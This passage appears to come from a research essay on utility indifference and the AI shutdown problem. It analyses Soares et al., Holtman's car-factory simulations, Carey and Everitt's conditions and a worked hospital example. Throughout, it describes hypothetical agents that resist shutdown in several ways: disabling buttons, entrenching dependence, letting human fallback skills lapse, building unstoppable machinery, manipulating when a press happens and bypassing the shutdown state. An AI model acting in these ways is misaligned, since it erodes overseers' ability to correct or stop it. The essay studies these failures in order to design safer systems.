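When interfering cut production by 1% or 2%, the agent left the button alone. When interfering had no effect on production, the agent was indifferent between leaving the button alone, pressing it and disabling it. When interfering raised production by 1% or 2%, the agent always interfered, but was indifferent between pressing the button and disabling it.

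A 1% rise in output is a tenth of a car for a single step and gives the agent an extra reward of 0.2. That was enough incentive for the agent to take away people's means of stopping petrol production. The correction function had made it indifferent to whether the button was pressed, so it had no reason to forgo even a tiny gain in output. Holtman explains that if the agent's ordinary reward gives it an incentive to press or disable the button, the correction does not cancel that incentive.

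*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found a similar sensitivity in a cruder form of indifference, where the agent's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect once it is in a state where people can press the button. The agent may still have a reason to avoid reaching that state, or to turn itself into an agent that has no button. In the paper's example, a slight disadvantage to avoiding the button was enough to make the agent accept shutdown.

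Holtman's simulation tests interference with the button, so applying its result to shutdown cost is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because the correction gives no weight to how an action affects the chance of the button being pressed. The agent will therefore prefer an action that improves production to one that doesn't, even if the productive action breaks the button or makes people reluctant to use it. But the simulation doesn't show how often useful work creates dependence, or how strongly that dependence would influence an overseer.

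### An overseer who is right not to press

Disabling a button takes a choice away from people, whereas an entrenched agent leaves them with the choice and makes one of the options worse. This may seem harmless if the board can still shut the agent down whenever it likes. Carey and Everitt define three conditions that help to identify what the board has lost:

- **Obedience.** The agent is certain to shut down properly if the human requests it. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is shutdown. The "do" means that the condition covers any request the human might make, including one she would not in fact have made.
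- **Vigilance.** As before, the human requests shutdown whenever she expects it to leave her better off. The agent has to make certain that this remains true of her.
- **Caution.** Shutdown would leave the human no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of utility, which the definition sets at 0. In symbols, E[U with S = 0] ≥ 0.

The compensated agent at e = 2 can satisfy the first two conditions. It shuts down on request and tells the board the truth, and the board presses the button whenever the hospital would lose more operations to a fault than the 30 it would lose to shutdown. But if the hospital treats its original shutdown loss of 10 operations as the neutral level, shutdown now leaves it 20 operations below that level, so the agent fails the third condition. The board would once have shut the agent down over a fault that meant losing 25 operations, but it is now right to tolerate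 such a fault because shutdown would mean losing 30.

Carey and Everitt introduced caution to stop an agent from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable. They prove that an obedient, vigilant and cautious agent leaves the human at or above the neutral level on average. Obedience and vigilance guarantee that she does at least as well on average as if the agent always shut down, because she requests shutdown whenever it is better for her and the agent obeys. Caution guarantees that always shutting down would leave her at or above the neutral level. Without caution, the agent is still at least as good as shutdown, but shutdown may have become very bad for her.

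The same gap appears in non-obstruction, a test of human control that Alex Turner proposed in 2020. An agent is non-obstructive if, for each way the human's values and requests might change together, she would still do at least as well as she would if the agent shut down. Carey and Everitt's Theorem 14 shows that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change that leaves the human vigilant. Caution is not part of the theorem, because non-obstruction compares the agent only with its own shutdown, and in both cases the agent has already reorganised the world.

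In the hospital, this comparison favours the entrenched agent. When the agent leaves the office alone, the hospital expects to lose 4.4 operations a year to faults and shutdowns, against 10 if it shut the agent down in every case. At e = 2, it expects to lose 9.4: 1.4 to minor faults, 2 to serious faults that the board now tolerates, and 6 to shutdowns. If it shut the agent down in every case, it would now lose 30. The hospital's expected losses have more than doubled, but the agent's advantage over shutdown has grown from 5.6 operations a year to 20.6.

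The better schedule may save more operations than the hospital loses in this way, and the board might then welcome the change. But the compensated agent ranks its options only by task utility, so it would make the change even if the hospital lost more operations than the schedule saved.

An agent can satisfy caution and still be so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. Suppose the agent finds a better timetable for a hospital, but the human office keeps its staff and its records. The board would be reluctant to lose the better timetable, so it would shut the agent down less often, but a shutdown would only return the hospital to where it started. If the office has closed and the hospital can no longer run the old timetable, a shutdown would leave the overseer below the neutral level. She has a sound reason to tolerate more faults in both cases.

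Carey and Everitt's guarantee for utility indifference applies only if shutdown would leave the human at or above the neutral level under every policy the agent could follow, so caution has to "come for free". The hospital does not meet this condition once e = 2 is possible, so the guarantee does not apply. Carey and Everitt also propose a different algorithm that imposes caution on the agent as a constraint.

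### A stipend or a bribe

A reader of the forum post *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* doubted whether one can separate doing a task well from discouraging shutdown. The reader imagined an AI whose job is to make money for its owner. It influences the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs a money-making AI, so its owner would lose the stipend by shutting it down. The stipend might be a legitimate way of making money for the owner, or a bribe to keep the AI running.

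Suppose an AI with exact compensation earns its owner 100 a month, and lobbying the government to pay the owner a stipend would reduce those earnings by 5. If the stipend is 20, lobbying raises the owner's income to 115, so the AI lobbies. If the stipend is 3, lobbying lowers the owner's income to 98, so it doesn't. An ordinary maximiser might lobby even for the smaller stipend, because the owner would then lose it by pressing the button. A bribe is a payment made to influence someone's decision. The compensated AI would make the same choice if the stipend had no effect on the owner's decision, so in this sense it isn't offering a bribe.

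A stipend of 20 is as hard for the owner to give up when the AI obtained it for the sake of the owner's income as when the AI wanted to avoid shutdown. Another reader suggested that researchers, if they had good enough tools, could examine the AI's reasoning to see whether it considered that the stipend would make shutdown less likely, and whether it treated this as an advantage, a disadvantage or a neutral side effect. This could expose an AI whose compensation was too small. But an AI with exact compensation would treat the effect as neutral and pass the check, and its owner would still be reluctant to shut it down.

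The first reader replied that purity of intention is hard to judge even in people. A revolutionary may sincerely want only to overthrow an unjust hierarchy and still end up in power, perhaps because humans evolved behaviours that tend to win it. Carey and Everitt avoid the problem by defining their conditions in terms of what an agent does and what results. They note that corrigibility, as Soares and colleagues describe it, partly concerns what the agent attempts. A definition based on behaviour is easier to test, since nobody has to look inside the agent or assume that it maximises utility. But it permits some influence that many people would object to. In one of their examples, an agent cures cancer while manipulating a human into giving it more computing power, and their conditions allow this if the human benefits overall.

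Intention still matters in practice because it affects how far the agent entrenches itself and how hard it resists if people try to undo the dependence without shutting it down. An ordinary maximiser entrenches to 4.6, compared with 2 for a compensated agent. If the board ordered the hospital to restore the scheduling office, the ordinary maximiser's expected utility would fall from about 90 to 70, while the compensated agent's would fall from 104 to 100. The compensated agent therefore has much less reason to oppose the order, but it still has some, because compensation covers only what it loses when the button is pressed.

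Holtman describes a case in which people enjoy the dependence. His factory agent might start and subsidise a hobby club whose members build petrol engines for fun, and then put those engines into its cars. The club helps production, and it also gives its members something to lose when people decide to end petrol production. Holtman asks what the agent should do after a press. It will probably stop paying the subsidy, but it is unclear whether it may disband the club or must stop members from starting another one with their own money. He suggests penalties that keep the agent's affairs separate from everyone else's, with property rights as a starting point for the boundary. The club crosses such a boundary because its engines are useful to the factory.

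### Making dependence expensive

In response to his own simulation, Holtman proposes designing the button so that the agent always reduces production if it presses or disables it. He thinks this is usually not very difficult. In his example design, a remote operations centre regularly sends the agent signed messages that give it permission to continue. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key from a guarded building, and either would take resources it could otherwise use to build cars. Designers could also add a penalty for any object that enters a safety zone around the agent's hardware, although Holtman accepts that the agent might find loopholes in the definition of the zone.

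*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes another use of relative cost. Its method lets the agent reject any update to its goal without penalty, so the original goal gives it no reason to avoid updates by other means. The agent then chooses the actions that would be best if it rejected updates, but does not actually reject them. The method aims to leave the agent just as effective when nobody requests an update. If the hospital agent's task utility stayed the same, it would presumably still choose e = 2, because that is the best action for an agent that expects to continue.

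Guarding a button is relatively easy because attacking it does nothing for car production, so designers can discourage attacks as strongly as they like without losing any cars. Dependence that comes from usefulness benefits the task, and a deterrent must outweigh that benefit. Suppose the designers penalise the hospital agent by k points of utility for each unit of entrenchment, e. The agent then maximises 100 + (4 − k)e − e² and chooses e = (4 − k)/2. A penalty of 2 reduces entrenchment from 2 to 1 and lowers task utility, not counting the penalty, from 104 to 103. A penalty of 4 eliminates entrenchment and lowers task utility to 100. The hospital therefore loses 3 points of useful work from the second half of the reduction, compared with 1 from the first.

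Holtman's reply therefore works best against the dependence that is least useful to the agent's task. If an open record format is almost as good for scheduling as one that only the agent can read, a modest penalty on the closed format will be enough to make the agent choose the open one. But designers need to know how useful each change is to set the right penalty. As with any penalty for entrenchment, they also need a definition of entrenchment that the agent cannot evade.

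Another of Holtman's suggestions might reduce the need for such a definition. An agent may buy the parts for its subordinate agents on the open market, and he suggests that society could ensure that parts with a built-in stop function are always cheaper. By the same reasoning, regulators or large hospitals could ensure that software other suppliers can take over costs less than software that locks its users in. The discount would have to exceed the closed software's scheduling advantage, because the compensated agent would still buy the closed software if it was 1% better for the task after the discount.

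## The view that an indifferent agent has no reason to keep shutdown cheap

So far, the hospital agent has made itself hard to replace by reassigning the schedulers or moving the records into a new system. Dependence can also grow while the agent simply does its job. Schedulers who never draw up a timetable forget how to do it, those who retire take their knowledge with them, and old software stops working with newer machines. Someone has to spend time and money to prevent this. Exact compensation gives the agent no reason to raise the cost of shutdown for its own protection, but also no reason to keep that cost from rising.

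Both results follow from Theorem 4, under which the agent ranks its first actions by the task utility it expects without a press. That ranking does not depend on how well or badly a shutdown would turn out, so the agent would not give up a hundredth of a point to make shutdown worse or better for the hospital.

### Machinery that does not stop

Soares and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that is starting a construction project and will write new software to control all the heavy machinery. It can make the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but writing this feature takes a little time and computing power that it could spend on the building. The compensated agent leaves the feature out, even if the shutdown utility, U_S, assigns a severe penalty when machines keep running after a press.

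Their Theorem 6 states this in general terms. Write v_N(a) for the task utility that the agent expects from a first action a if there is no press, and v_S(a) for the shutdown utility that it expects if there is one. Compare a careful action, which keeps the machines stoppable, with a careless one:

ε = v_N(careless) − v_N(careful) > 0

δ = v_S(careful) − v_S(careless) > 0

Here ε is how much carelessness improves the task outcome, and δ is how much worse it makes a shutdown. By the theorem, the agent prefers the careless action however small ε is and however large δ is.

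The compensation term explains why. In this notation it is

f(a) = v_N(a) − v_S(a).

Switching from the careful action to the careless one raises the bonus, v_N, by ε. It also lowers the penalty, v_S, by δ, because the agent now expects less utility from a shutdown. The formula subtracts v_S, so the compensation rises by ε + δ. If someone presses the button, the agent loses δ in shutdown utility but receives ε + δ more in compensation, so it ends up ε better off. It is also ε better off if nobody presses the button. Suppose that making the machines stoppable lowers task utility by 0.01 and leaving them unstoppable lowers shutdown utility by 1,000. The careless agent's compensation rises by 1,000.01, so it gains 0.01 whether or not anyone presses the button.

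Arbital's entry on Armstrong's proposal credits this argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, two of the 2015 paper's co-authors, and draws a general warning from it: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." The compensation subtracts U_S, so anything that ruins a shutdown increases the compensation.

Soares and colleagues thought this flaw harder to repair than the other flaws they found, because compensating the agent for what it loses in a shutdown is central to the balancing technique. They added that another version by Armstrong avoids this failure but still makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs. Theorem 6 therefore applies only to the 2015 formula and others that balance the two cases in the same way.

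### The lapsed fallback

Unlike the heavy machinery, which belongs to the agent, the hospital's schedulers are people who could do the agent's work after a shutdown. Theorem 6 also applies to them, because the designers can make U_S measure anything they choose, including harm to patients.

In the simpler version of the hospital, without the useful reorganisations, the agent leaves the human office alone and has a task utility of 100. The schedulers keep their jobs, but they will lose their skills unless the agent regularly gives them the timetable to practise on. They work more slowly than the agent, so practice lowers the agent's task utility to 99. With practice, a shutdown would lead to 10 cancelled operations. Without it, the number would eventually reach 60, the same as after heavy entrenchment.

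Suppose the designers foresee this and include the hospital's losses in U_S. A proper shutdown then scores minus one point for each cancelled operation, and disobeying the shutdown button scores even lower.

| | Keep the schedulers in practice | Let their skills lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Task utility if no press | 99 | 100 |
| Operations lost in a shutdown | 10 | 60 |
| Shutdown utility | −10 | −60 |
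| Compensation term | 109 | 160 |
| Total utility after a press | 99 | 100 |

The agent lets the fallback lapse. The extra 50 cancelled operations lower its shutdown utility by 50, but its compensation rises by 51. Giving the operations more weight would not change this choice. If each one counted for 1,000 points, the shutdown utilities would be −10,000 with the fallback and −60,000 without it, the compensation would be 10,099 and 60,100, and the totals would still be 99 and 100.

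Including human losses in U_S does improve the agent's behavior once someone has pressed the button, because the agent then chooses its final action by U_S alone. It might spend its last days handing over records and explaining the next month's timetable. Carey and Everitt similarly write that an agent should ideally "responsibly return control back to the user" as it shuts down. But even a careful agent can only hand over to the staff who are there, and a scheduler who last drew up a timetable five years ago may need months to relearn the job.

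Without compensation, the same U_S would give the agent one reason to keep the schedulers in practice and another to let their skills lapse. A board with a fixed rule presses the button after any serious fault, so the press probability is 0.30 whether or not the schedulers practice. An uncompensated agent then expects 0.70 × 99 − 0.30 × 10 = 66.3 if it keeps them in practice and 0.70 × 100 − 0.30 × 60 = 52 if it does not, so it continues the practice. Under a board that weighs the harm of a shutdown, letting the skills lapse also cuts the press probability to 0.05. The agent then expects 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 60 = 92 from the lapse, so it stops the practice to avoid being shut down. Compensation removes both this harmful motive and the useful motive to prepare for a possible shutdown.

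The hospital expects to lose 10 more operations a year, just as it would if the agent had dismantled the office on purpose. The agent gained one point of task utility, and would have made the same choice for a thousandth of a point.

### Equipment for after the press

Holtman found this behaviour in his car factory simulation. He added a process that would leave the agent unable to build electric cars at the tenth time step, after people had pressed the button to end petrol production. The agent could stop the process at the third step, but doing so meant building one fewer car.

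The uncompensated agent paid for it to protect its means of building electric cars, which it expected to do eventually. It also lobbied to delay the press, as it had in the earlier runs. The compensated agent neither lobbied nor paid. It built petrol cars for six steps, accepted the press, built electric cars for three steps and then produced nothing, since each petrol car now carried a negative reward.

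These totals are for a factory that runs for 25 steps, and they ignore the simulation's discount on later rewards. If the compensated agent lets the process run, it collects 120 before the press and 30 afterwards. Its compensation is the 380 it would have earned from further petrol production minus that 30, or 350, which brings the total to 500. If it stops the process, it collects 118 before the press, 190 afterwards and 190 in compensation, a total of 498. The agent would therefore let the process run, giving up 160 electric cars after the press to build one more petrol car before it.

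In another of Holtman's simulations, the agent could build a second petrol assembly line, run by a subordinate agent that either obeyed a stop signal or ignored it. Both kinds cost the same. After the button press, a line that could not be stopped would keep making ten petrol cars per step, at a penalty of 20 per step. The uncompensated agent chose the stoppable line. The compensated agent was indifferent between the two, so its choice would depend on an arbitrary detail of how it breaks ties.

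Even when Holtman's compensated agents had a production line that could be stopped, they were slow to stop it. The stop signal took one step to arrive, so the uncompensated agent sent it just before the button was pressed. The compensated agents waited until after the press, and the line built ten more petrol cars that people had already decided against.

Holtman concluded that the five requirements from 2015 were incomplete and added a sixth, that the agent should have reason to maintain the sensors and actuators it needs for its shutdown behaviour to be at least minimally successful. With an extra term in its reward, his agent gave up the car and stopped the process.

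Holtman, however, disputes the 2015 claim by Soares and colleagues that a compensated agent rewriting its own code would not accept the slightest inconvenience to preserve its shutdown behaviour. He argues that this conclusion comes partly from their model, in which the utility function sits outside the world and no event can damage it. When he placed the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent could alter it, the agent protected the part that applies after the button is pressed. He offered it an action that would change its later reward for petrol cars without affecting current production. The agent never took this action when the change would have made it go on building petrol cars after the press.

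The agent protects its goal and neglects its equipment because of how Holtman's correction calculates the penalty. The correction subtracts what an agent with the proper shutdown reward could achieve from the same state of the world. If the equipment is broken, such an agent would also achieve less, so the penalty shrinks by the same amount and the real agent is no worse off. But if the real agent has corrupted its own shutdown reward, an agent with the proper reward would still do well. The penalty then stays the same while the real agent achieves less, which leaves it worse off. Holtman proves that this gives the agent a reason to keep its shutdown reward intact whenever there is some chance of a press.

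The agent has no reason to preserve the hospital schedulers' skills. Once those skills are gone, even an agent with a perfect shutdown reward could not hand the work over easily, so the penalty shrinks and the compensation covers the loss. The agent could maintain its own readiness to obey while the hospital steadily lost the ability to manage without it.

### A guarantee that assumes cheap shutdown

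Carey and Everitt's Proposition 16 gives conditions under which utility indifference does keep people safe. It guarantees an agent that leaves the human vigilant, never in fact disobeys a request to shut down, and is cautious. The guarantee has four conditions:

1. Any first action that is best for the task, assuming no request comes, leaves the human vigilant.
2. After any such first action, the agent can still obey a request.
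3. Whatever the agent does, a request and the absence of one both remain possible.
4. Whatever the agent does, shutdown would leave the human at or above the neutral level.

Caution follows directly from the fourth condition, which already contains that conclusion. Most of the rest of the proof shows that the agent will obey. Carey and Everitt use a shutdown utility that deducts k points if the agent fails to shut down, and they prove that a large enough k makes obedience the best final action. But k has no such effect on the first action, because the compensation offsets any change in the utility the agent expects from a shutdown. So no value of k would give the hospital agent a reason to keep the schedulers in practice.

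The second condition likewise excludes the case of the heavy machinery, because it assumes that the agent has not already built something it cannot stop. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a utility-indifferent agent may build such a thing.

The fourth condition covers every policy the agent could follow, but the proof needs only the chosen policy to be cautious, so one could weaken the condition to cover only that policy. This would help where a possible policy, such as heavy entrenchment, makes people dependent but harms the task. It would not help with the lapsed fallback. If the neutral level is the hospital's original loss of 10 operations, a shutdown under the chosen policy falls 50 operations below that level.

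Proposition 16 is therefore most useful where people could easily replace the agent no matter what it did. A program that recommends films might qualify. For an agent that runs a hospital or an electricity grid, someone other than the agent has to keep the fourth condition true.

### How much to spend on staying easy to stop

The designers may have no grounds for complaint if the agent neglects its replacements. Soares and colleagues' fifth requirement is that the agent otherwise maximises U_N, and such an agent prefers a U_N of 100 to a U_N of 99. They say that the behaviour in the machinery example is necessary if the agent is to act exactly like a U_N maximiser before the button is pressed. Their fourth requirement, that any agents it builds must also obey shutdown commands, conflicts with the fifth whenever obedience lowers U_N.

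On this defence, utility indifference was meant to stop the agent from trying to control whether the button is pressed, and the hospital is responsible for its own contingency plans. The board can order the schedulers to practise regularly, and the agent has little reason to oppose the order because it would lower the agent's utility by only one point. Thorstad similarly treats repairing and preserving safety measures as separate from the shutdown problem he discusses, and Thornley's three requirements do not mention either task.

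An agent may also have its own reasons to keep some kinds of control. Holtman expects that an advanced agent in an unpredictable world will usually build subordinates that it can stop and redirect, because its plans may change. Similarly, the hospital agent might want a backup in case its servers fail, since operations cancelled during a breakdown count against its task utility. But these are reasons to keep whatever serves the agent while it is in charge. Subordinates that answer to the agent don't help a board that wants to do without it. A second copy of the agent could cover a server failure better than a room of schedulers, but a proper shutdown would switch off the copy too.

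The defence also relies on the board noticing the problem in time. Soares and colleagues' informal description of corrigibility includes a tendency to repair safety measures that break, "or at least to notify programmers" of the breakage. One message would be enough to tell the board that its schedulers have lost their skills, but a compensated agent would not send it if its task utility gave no credit for doing so.

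Designers include a shutdown button in case U_N contains mistakes, and failing to value a trained human office is one such mistake. Until someone corrects it, the agent makes shutdown more disruptive, which weakens the safeguard against such mistakes. Soares and colleagues would ideally like a system that in some sense understands that it may be flawed, though they admit that nobody knows how to formalise this. A commenter on the Arbital entry objects that utility indifference treats only the symptoms of lacking this understanding. The compensated agent does behave as though U_N were correct until someone presses the button.

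If the agent should spend resources to stay easy to stop, its designers have to decide how much. Soares and colleagues leave this question open, but they reject the idea that an agent should preserve its ability to shut down "at all costs". Such an agent might spend large amounts of time and money repeatedly checking that it could shut down. In the hospital, it might cancel operations so that a third shift of schedulers could rehearse for a shutdown. Holtman saw the same danger in giving an agent a large penalty for any change to its reward function. An agent with that penalty could divert resources into protecting itself from giant meteorites, and an attacker could extort two cars from it by threatening to alter its reward function, even if the threat was barely credible.

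For the hospital, a sensible limit depends on how many operations a point of task utility is worth. Practice saves an expected 10 operations a year, so it is worthwhile if the lost point represents fewer than 10. The board could make that comparison, but the compensated agent never does, because its calculation leaves out the 10 operations. Thorstad argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and that people need to know how much real systems resist shutdown before they can tell whether the tax is justified.

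Newer methods have not settled the matter. *Corrigibility Transformation* claims to meet the first, second, third and fifth of the 2015 requirements, with an extension for the fourth. Of Carey and Everitt's conditions, it addresses only obedience and leaves vigilance and harmless shutdown to the designers' original goal. For the hospital, this means putting the value of the fallback into the task utility, where it would affect the agent's choice. Two points for a trained office would raise the careful option from 99 to 101, and the agent would keep the schedulers trained. But the designers would have to reward the trained office itself, not the avoidance of cancelled operations, because U_N applies only when nobody presses the button and so no shutdown cancels operations.

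## The view that some compensation creates new incentives

The hospital example assumes that the board's decision to press the shutdown button doesn't depend on how well the scheduling is going. Few real overseers would fit that assumption, because they press in response to what the agent achieves or fails to achieve. Soares and colleagues showed that when the assumption fails, their own formula can give an agent new reasons to cause or prevent a press. Depending on when the overseer tends to press, the agent could act on those reasons by making people dependent on it.

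### A coin, an arm and a button

In their example, an agent is waiting for a coin toss. Its task utility will be 10 if heads and 0 if tails. It can either watch the toss or build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

A compensated agent ranks its first actions by the task utility it expects given that the button is not pressed. If it only watches, whether the button is pressed doesn't depend on the coin, so the agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. It would do so even if building the arm lowered its task utility by almost 5.

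The agent has calculated correctly, because the formula rewards it for having the arm. The compensation term is based on what the agent would expect if the button were not pressed, and once the arm is in place, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads. If the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent ends up with a total of 10, even though it lost the toss.

Soares and colleagues compare this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, whether or not the action causes that outcome. David Lewis objected in 1981 that following the theory amounts to "an irrational policy of managing the news". If an agent was certain that nobody would press the button, and saw that it had built the arm, it would have to conclude that the coin would land heads. The compensated agent acts as though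 it had reached that conclusion.

Armstrong and O'Rourke proved that a gambler certain of tails and a gambler promised a fixed sum for heads behave alike only for events whose probability the agent cannot change. The arm changes the probability of a press, so the comparison does not cover this case.

The same reasoning favours wild gambles. If an agent arranges for the shutdown button to be pressed after every outcome except the best one, it can expect the best one, however unlikely that outcome is. Soares and colleagues suggest that an agent that cannot reach the button may commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it gets a result it doesn't want, so that people press the button.

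Other formulas have a similar flaw. Arbital's entry on Armstrong's proposal considers an agent that always weights its task utility at 75% and its shutdown utility at 25%, whatever the real chance that the button will be pressed. This agent might buy a lottery ticket and commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses. It would then act as though the ticket had a 75% chance of winning. The entry calls a button used in this way an "outcome pump".

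Setting the weights to the real probability that the button is pressed does not solve the problem. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. If the agent plans to press the button after an impact, the probability of a press becomes 99%. With that weight, the agent does better if it plans to press the button after a miss instead, which lowers the probability to 1%. With the new weight, it does better if it returns to its original plan, so it never settles on either plan.

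### Overseers who press after good results

A general formula shows how far this effect can distort the agent's choices. Let W be the task utility the agent would get if nobody stopped it, and let "press" equal 1 if the overseer presses the button and 0 otherwise. The average of W over the cases without a press is

E[W | no press] = E[W × (1 − press)] / P(no press).

The covariance of W and press measures whether they tend to be high together:

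Cov(W, press) = E[W × press] − E[W] × P(press).

It is positive if the overseer tends to press when W is high, negative if the overseer tends to press when W is low, and zero if the two are unrelated. Using it to replace E[W × press] in the numerator gives

E[W | no press] = E[W] − Cov(W, press) / P(no press).

The last term was zero in the earlier hospital tables. In the coin example, the arm makes the covariance −2.5 and the probability of no press 0.5, so the agent's expectation rises from 5 to 10.

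Now suppose the hospital's designers mistakenly gave the agent a task utility that counts completed operations but ignores complications. The agent starts sending patients home early to free up beds. This has a 50% chance of working, which gives a task utility of 100, and a 50% chance of failing, which gives 0. If it works, many patients come back with infections, and the board presses the button with probability 0.9. If it fails, fewer patients go home early, and the board presses the button with probability 0.1.

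The average of W is 50, but most of the cases without a press are failures. The covariance is 20 and the probability of no press is 0.5, so the agent expects 50 − 20/0.5 = 10. If the agent first makes the hospital so dependent on it that the board presses with probability 0.1 whether the task succeeds or fails, the covariance falls to zero and the agent expects 50. It would therefore give up as much as 40 in task utility to entrench itself. An ordinary maximiser that gets 0 from shutdown would give up about 44 for the same change, so compensation removes very little of the incentive.

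This does not contradict Theorem 4. The agent still will not give up any of the task utility it expects if the button is not pressed, but that expectation depends on which outcomes lead to a press.

Soares and colleagues similarly warned that if an agent realised people would try to shut it down after what it considered very good news, it would have an incentive to "modify the programmers" so that they no longer reacted that way. Soares and colleagues did not discuss dependence, but raising the shutdown cost can change people's reactions without deceiving or drugging anyone. The board still sees the infections but decides against a shutdown because it would be too costly.

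This is also one of the situations where a shutdown button matters most, because an agent that pursues a mistaken goal very successfully may produce the results its designers want to stop. The better the board is at catching such results, the more the agent gains by weakening the board's response.

Suppose instead that the task utility is sound and the board presses mostly after failures, with probability 0.1 when W is 100 and 0.9 when W is 0. The covariance is now −20 and the agent expects 90. Entrenchment that lowered the probability of a press after failure to 0.1 would reduce the agent's expected utility to 50, so the agent would give up as much as 40 to avoid it. It might even give up some utility to keep the human schedulers in practice, which it had no reason to do when a press was unrelated to its results.

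This incentive happens to help the hospital, but it is no more trustworthy than the arm. If the agent could make the board certain to press after every failure, its expected utility would rise from 90 to 100. To achieve this, it might exaggerate its failures or deliberately make them worse.

Carey and Everitt's safety guarantee for utility indifference excludes an agent that deceives the board about the infections, because they assume that the human stays vigilant. They also assume that shutdown would still do people little harm, and only this assumption excludes an agent that openly makes itself indispensable.

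### Probabilities close to zero

The size of the distortion depends on how often the overseer presses, because the formula divides by the probability of no press. Suppose W is again equally likely to be 100 or 0, but the board presses with probability only 0.01 after a success and 0.001 after a failure. The agent expects about 49.8, so it would give up only about 0.2 to remove the difference between these probabilities. A board that hardly ever presses creates little incentive, even if it presses ten times as often after good results.

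The result is very different when a press is almost certain. Suppose the hospital has announced that it will end a trial of the agent on a fixed date, with few exceptions. The board presses with probability 0.999 if the trial has gone well by the agent's measure and 0.99 if it has gone badly. Exceptions are ten times as common for bad trials as for good ones, so the agent expects only about 9. If the board pressed with probability 0.99 in both cases, the agent would expect 50. It would therefore give up about 41 in task utility for that change, which would alter the board's decision in fewer than one case in a hundred.

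Gambles become attractive for the same reason. A plan with a 1% chance of earning 1,000 and a 99% chance of earning nothing is worth 10 on average. If the board never presses after a success and overlooks one failure in a thousand, the agent values the plan at about 910 and prefers it to a safe plan worth 100. If the board overlooked one failure in a hundred, the value would fall to about 503. The agent's choices would depend heavily on its estimate of how often the board overlooks a failure, and the designers would have little experience to check that estimate against because such oversights are very rare.

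Carey and Everitt assume that pressing the button and not pressing it both remain possible. This assumption does not rule out such distortions, because it holds even if either outcome has a probability of only one in a million.

The compensation term is undefined when the probability it conditions on is exactly zero. This happened when Holtman applied the 2015 formula to a perfectly predictable button press. He set the simulator to replace undefined values with zero, and the agent lobbied to delay the press. Using a different constant would not have made the agent indifferent either.

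He then calculated both parts of the compensation without assuming that the button would or would not be pressed. The agent stopped lobbying when its lobbying power was 0.2 or 0.5, but at 1.0 and above it lobbied for an earlier press. The calculation went back one step before the press, so it counted that step's production again. Nine petrol cars are worth 18 under the reward used before the press and −18 under the one used afterwards. The difference gave the agent a bonus of 36 when the button was pressed, and it wanted the bonus early because the simulation discounts later rewards.

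### Compensation calculated at the moment of the press

Holtman's correction function, f_c, avoids these problems by calculating the compensation from the situation when the press occurs. In the coin example, an agent that has seen tails would have earned nothing by continuing, so under f_c a press leaves it with a total of 0 instead of 10. Watching the coin and building the arm are then each worth 5.

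In the hospital, the agent ends up with 100 if the board presses after a success and 0 if it presses after a failure. The agent gets the same total in each situation whether or not the board presses, so it ranks its actions by E[W] and the covariance disappears.

| When the board presses | Probability of a press if W = 100 | Probability of a press if W = 0 | Ordinary maximiser | 2015 compensation | Compensation at the press |
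|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly after successes | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Mostly after failures | 0.1 | 0.9 | 45 | 90 | 50 |
| Rarely in either case | 0.1 | 0.1 | 45 | 50 | 50 |

With this compensation, the agent would give up nothing to move the board from one row to another. Soares and colleagues had suspected that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the flaw, and left the details to later work. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward is similar because it depends on the agent's history up to just after the switch.

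Holtman tested the three approaches with a gamble. At the third time step, his factory agent could build an arm at no cost and bet that step's production. If it won, it built 20 cars instead of the usual 10. If it lost, it built none and the arm pressed the button. He varied the chance of winning from 0.3 to 0.7.

The uncompensated agent gambled only when its chance of winning was 0.7, because losing would also end its petrol production early. The agent with the 2015 compensation gambled every time, even when its chance was 0.3. The agent with f_c considered only the odds, so it refused below 0.5, was indifferent at 0.5 and gambled above that.

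Even this agent built an arm that pressed its own button when the odds were good. Holtman counts this as a failure to meet the requirement that the agent not cause a press. But the agent built the arm for the cars and gained nothing from the arm itself. If it could take the same bet without the arm, and building the arm used up resources, it would not build one.

The new correction created an unexpected incentive, which Holtman named virtual self-sabotage. The penalty in f_c is what an imagined substitute with only the after-press reward would earn. The real agent could build a device that reads the reward function stored in its hardware and slows electric car production if it finds only the after-press reward. The real agent stores the full combined function, so it never triggers the device. In the calculation, the substitute does trigger it and earns less, which shrinks the penalty and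 increases the real agent's reward.

In Holtman's simulation, the agent built the device at all five levels of lobbying power he tried, from 0.6 to 1.5, and lobbied for people to press the button earlier to collect the gain sooner. The device gave the agent a reason to influence the timing of the press, but it would not have made people more dependent on the factory, since it never operates in reality. Holtman removed the incentive to build the device by giving the substitute the same stored reward function as the real agent, so that no device could distinguish them.

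### Going around the button

Calculating the compensation when people press the shutdown button does not help if the agent can avoid situations in which they are able to press it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* illustrates this with a game between a human and a robot that has a 10% chance of a programming error. One of the robot's possible actions earns the human 2 or loses her 50, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The error reverses a sign, so a faulty robot rates the harmful version of the action at 54. This harm would occur in 5% of games, an average loss to the human of 2.5 per game, while the most she can gain in any game is 2.

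A shutdown button makes the game worth playing for the human. The robot must pass through a state in which she can order it to shut down, and the designers have hard-coded it to obey. She can first tell it to take a safe action worth 1, then shut it down if it heads for the risky one instead, which gains her 0.9 on average.

The paper then adds a route to the risky action that bypasses this state. Compensation fixed at the state itself stops a faulty robot from taking the bypass only if the bypass gives it slightly less utility than the normal route. If the bypass gives it slightly more, perhaps because the robot can use the button's hardware for something else, it takes the bypass and the game is again a losing one for the human.

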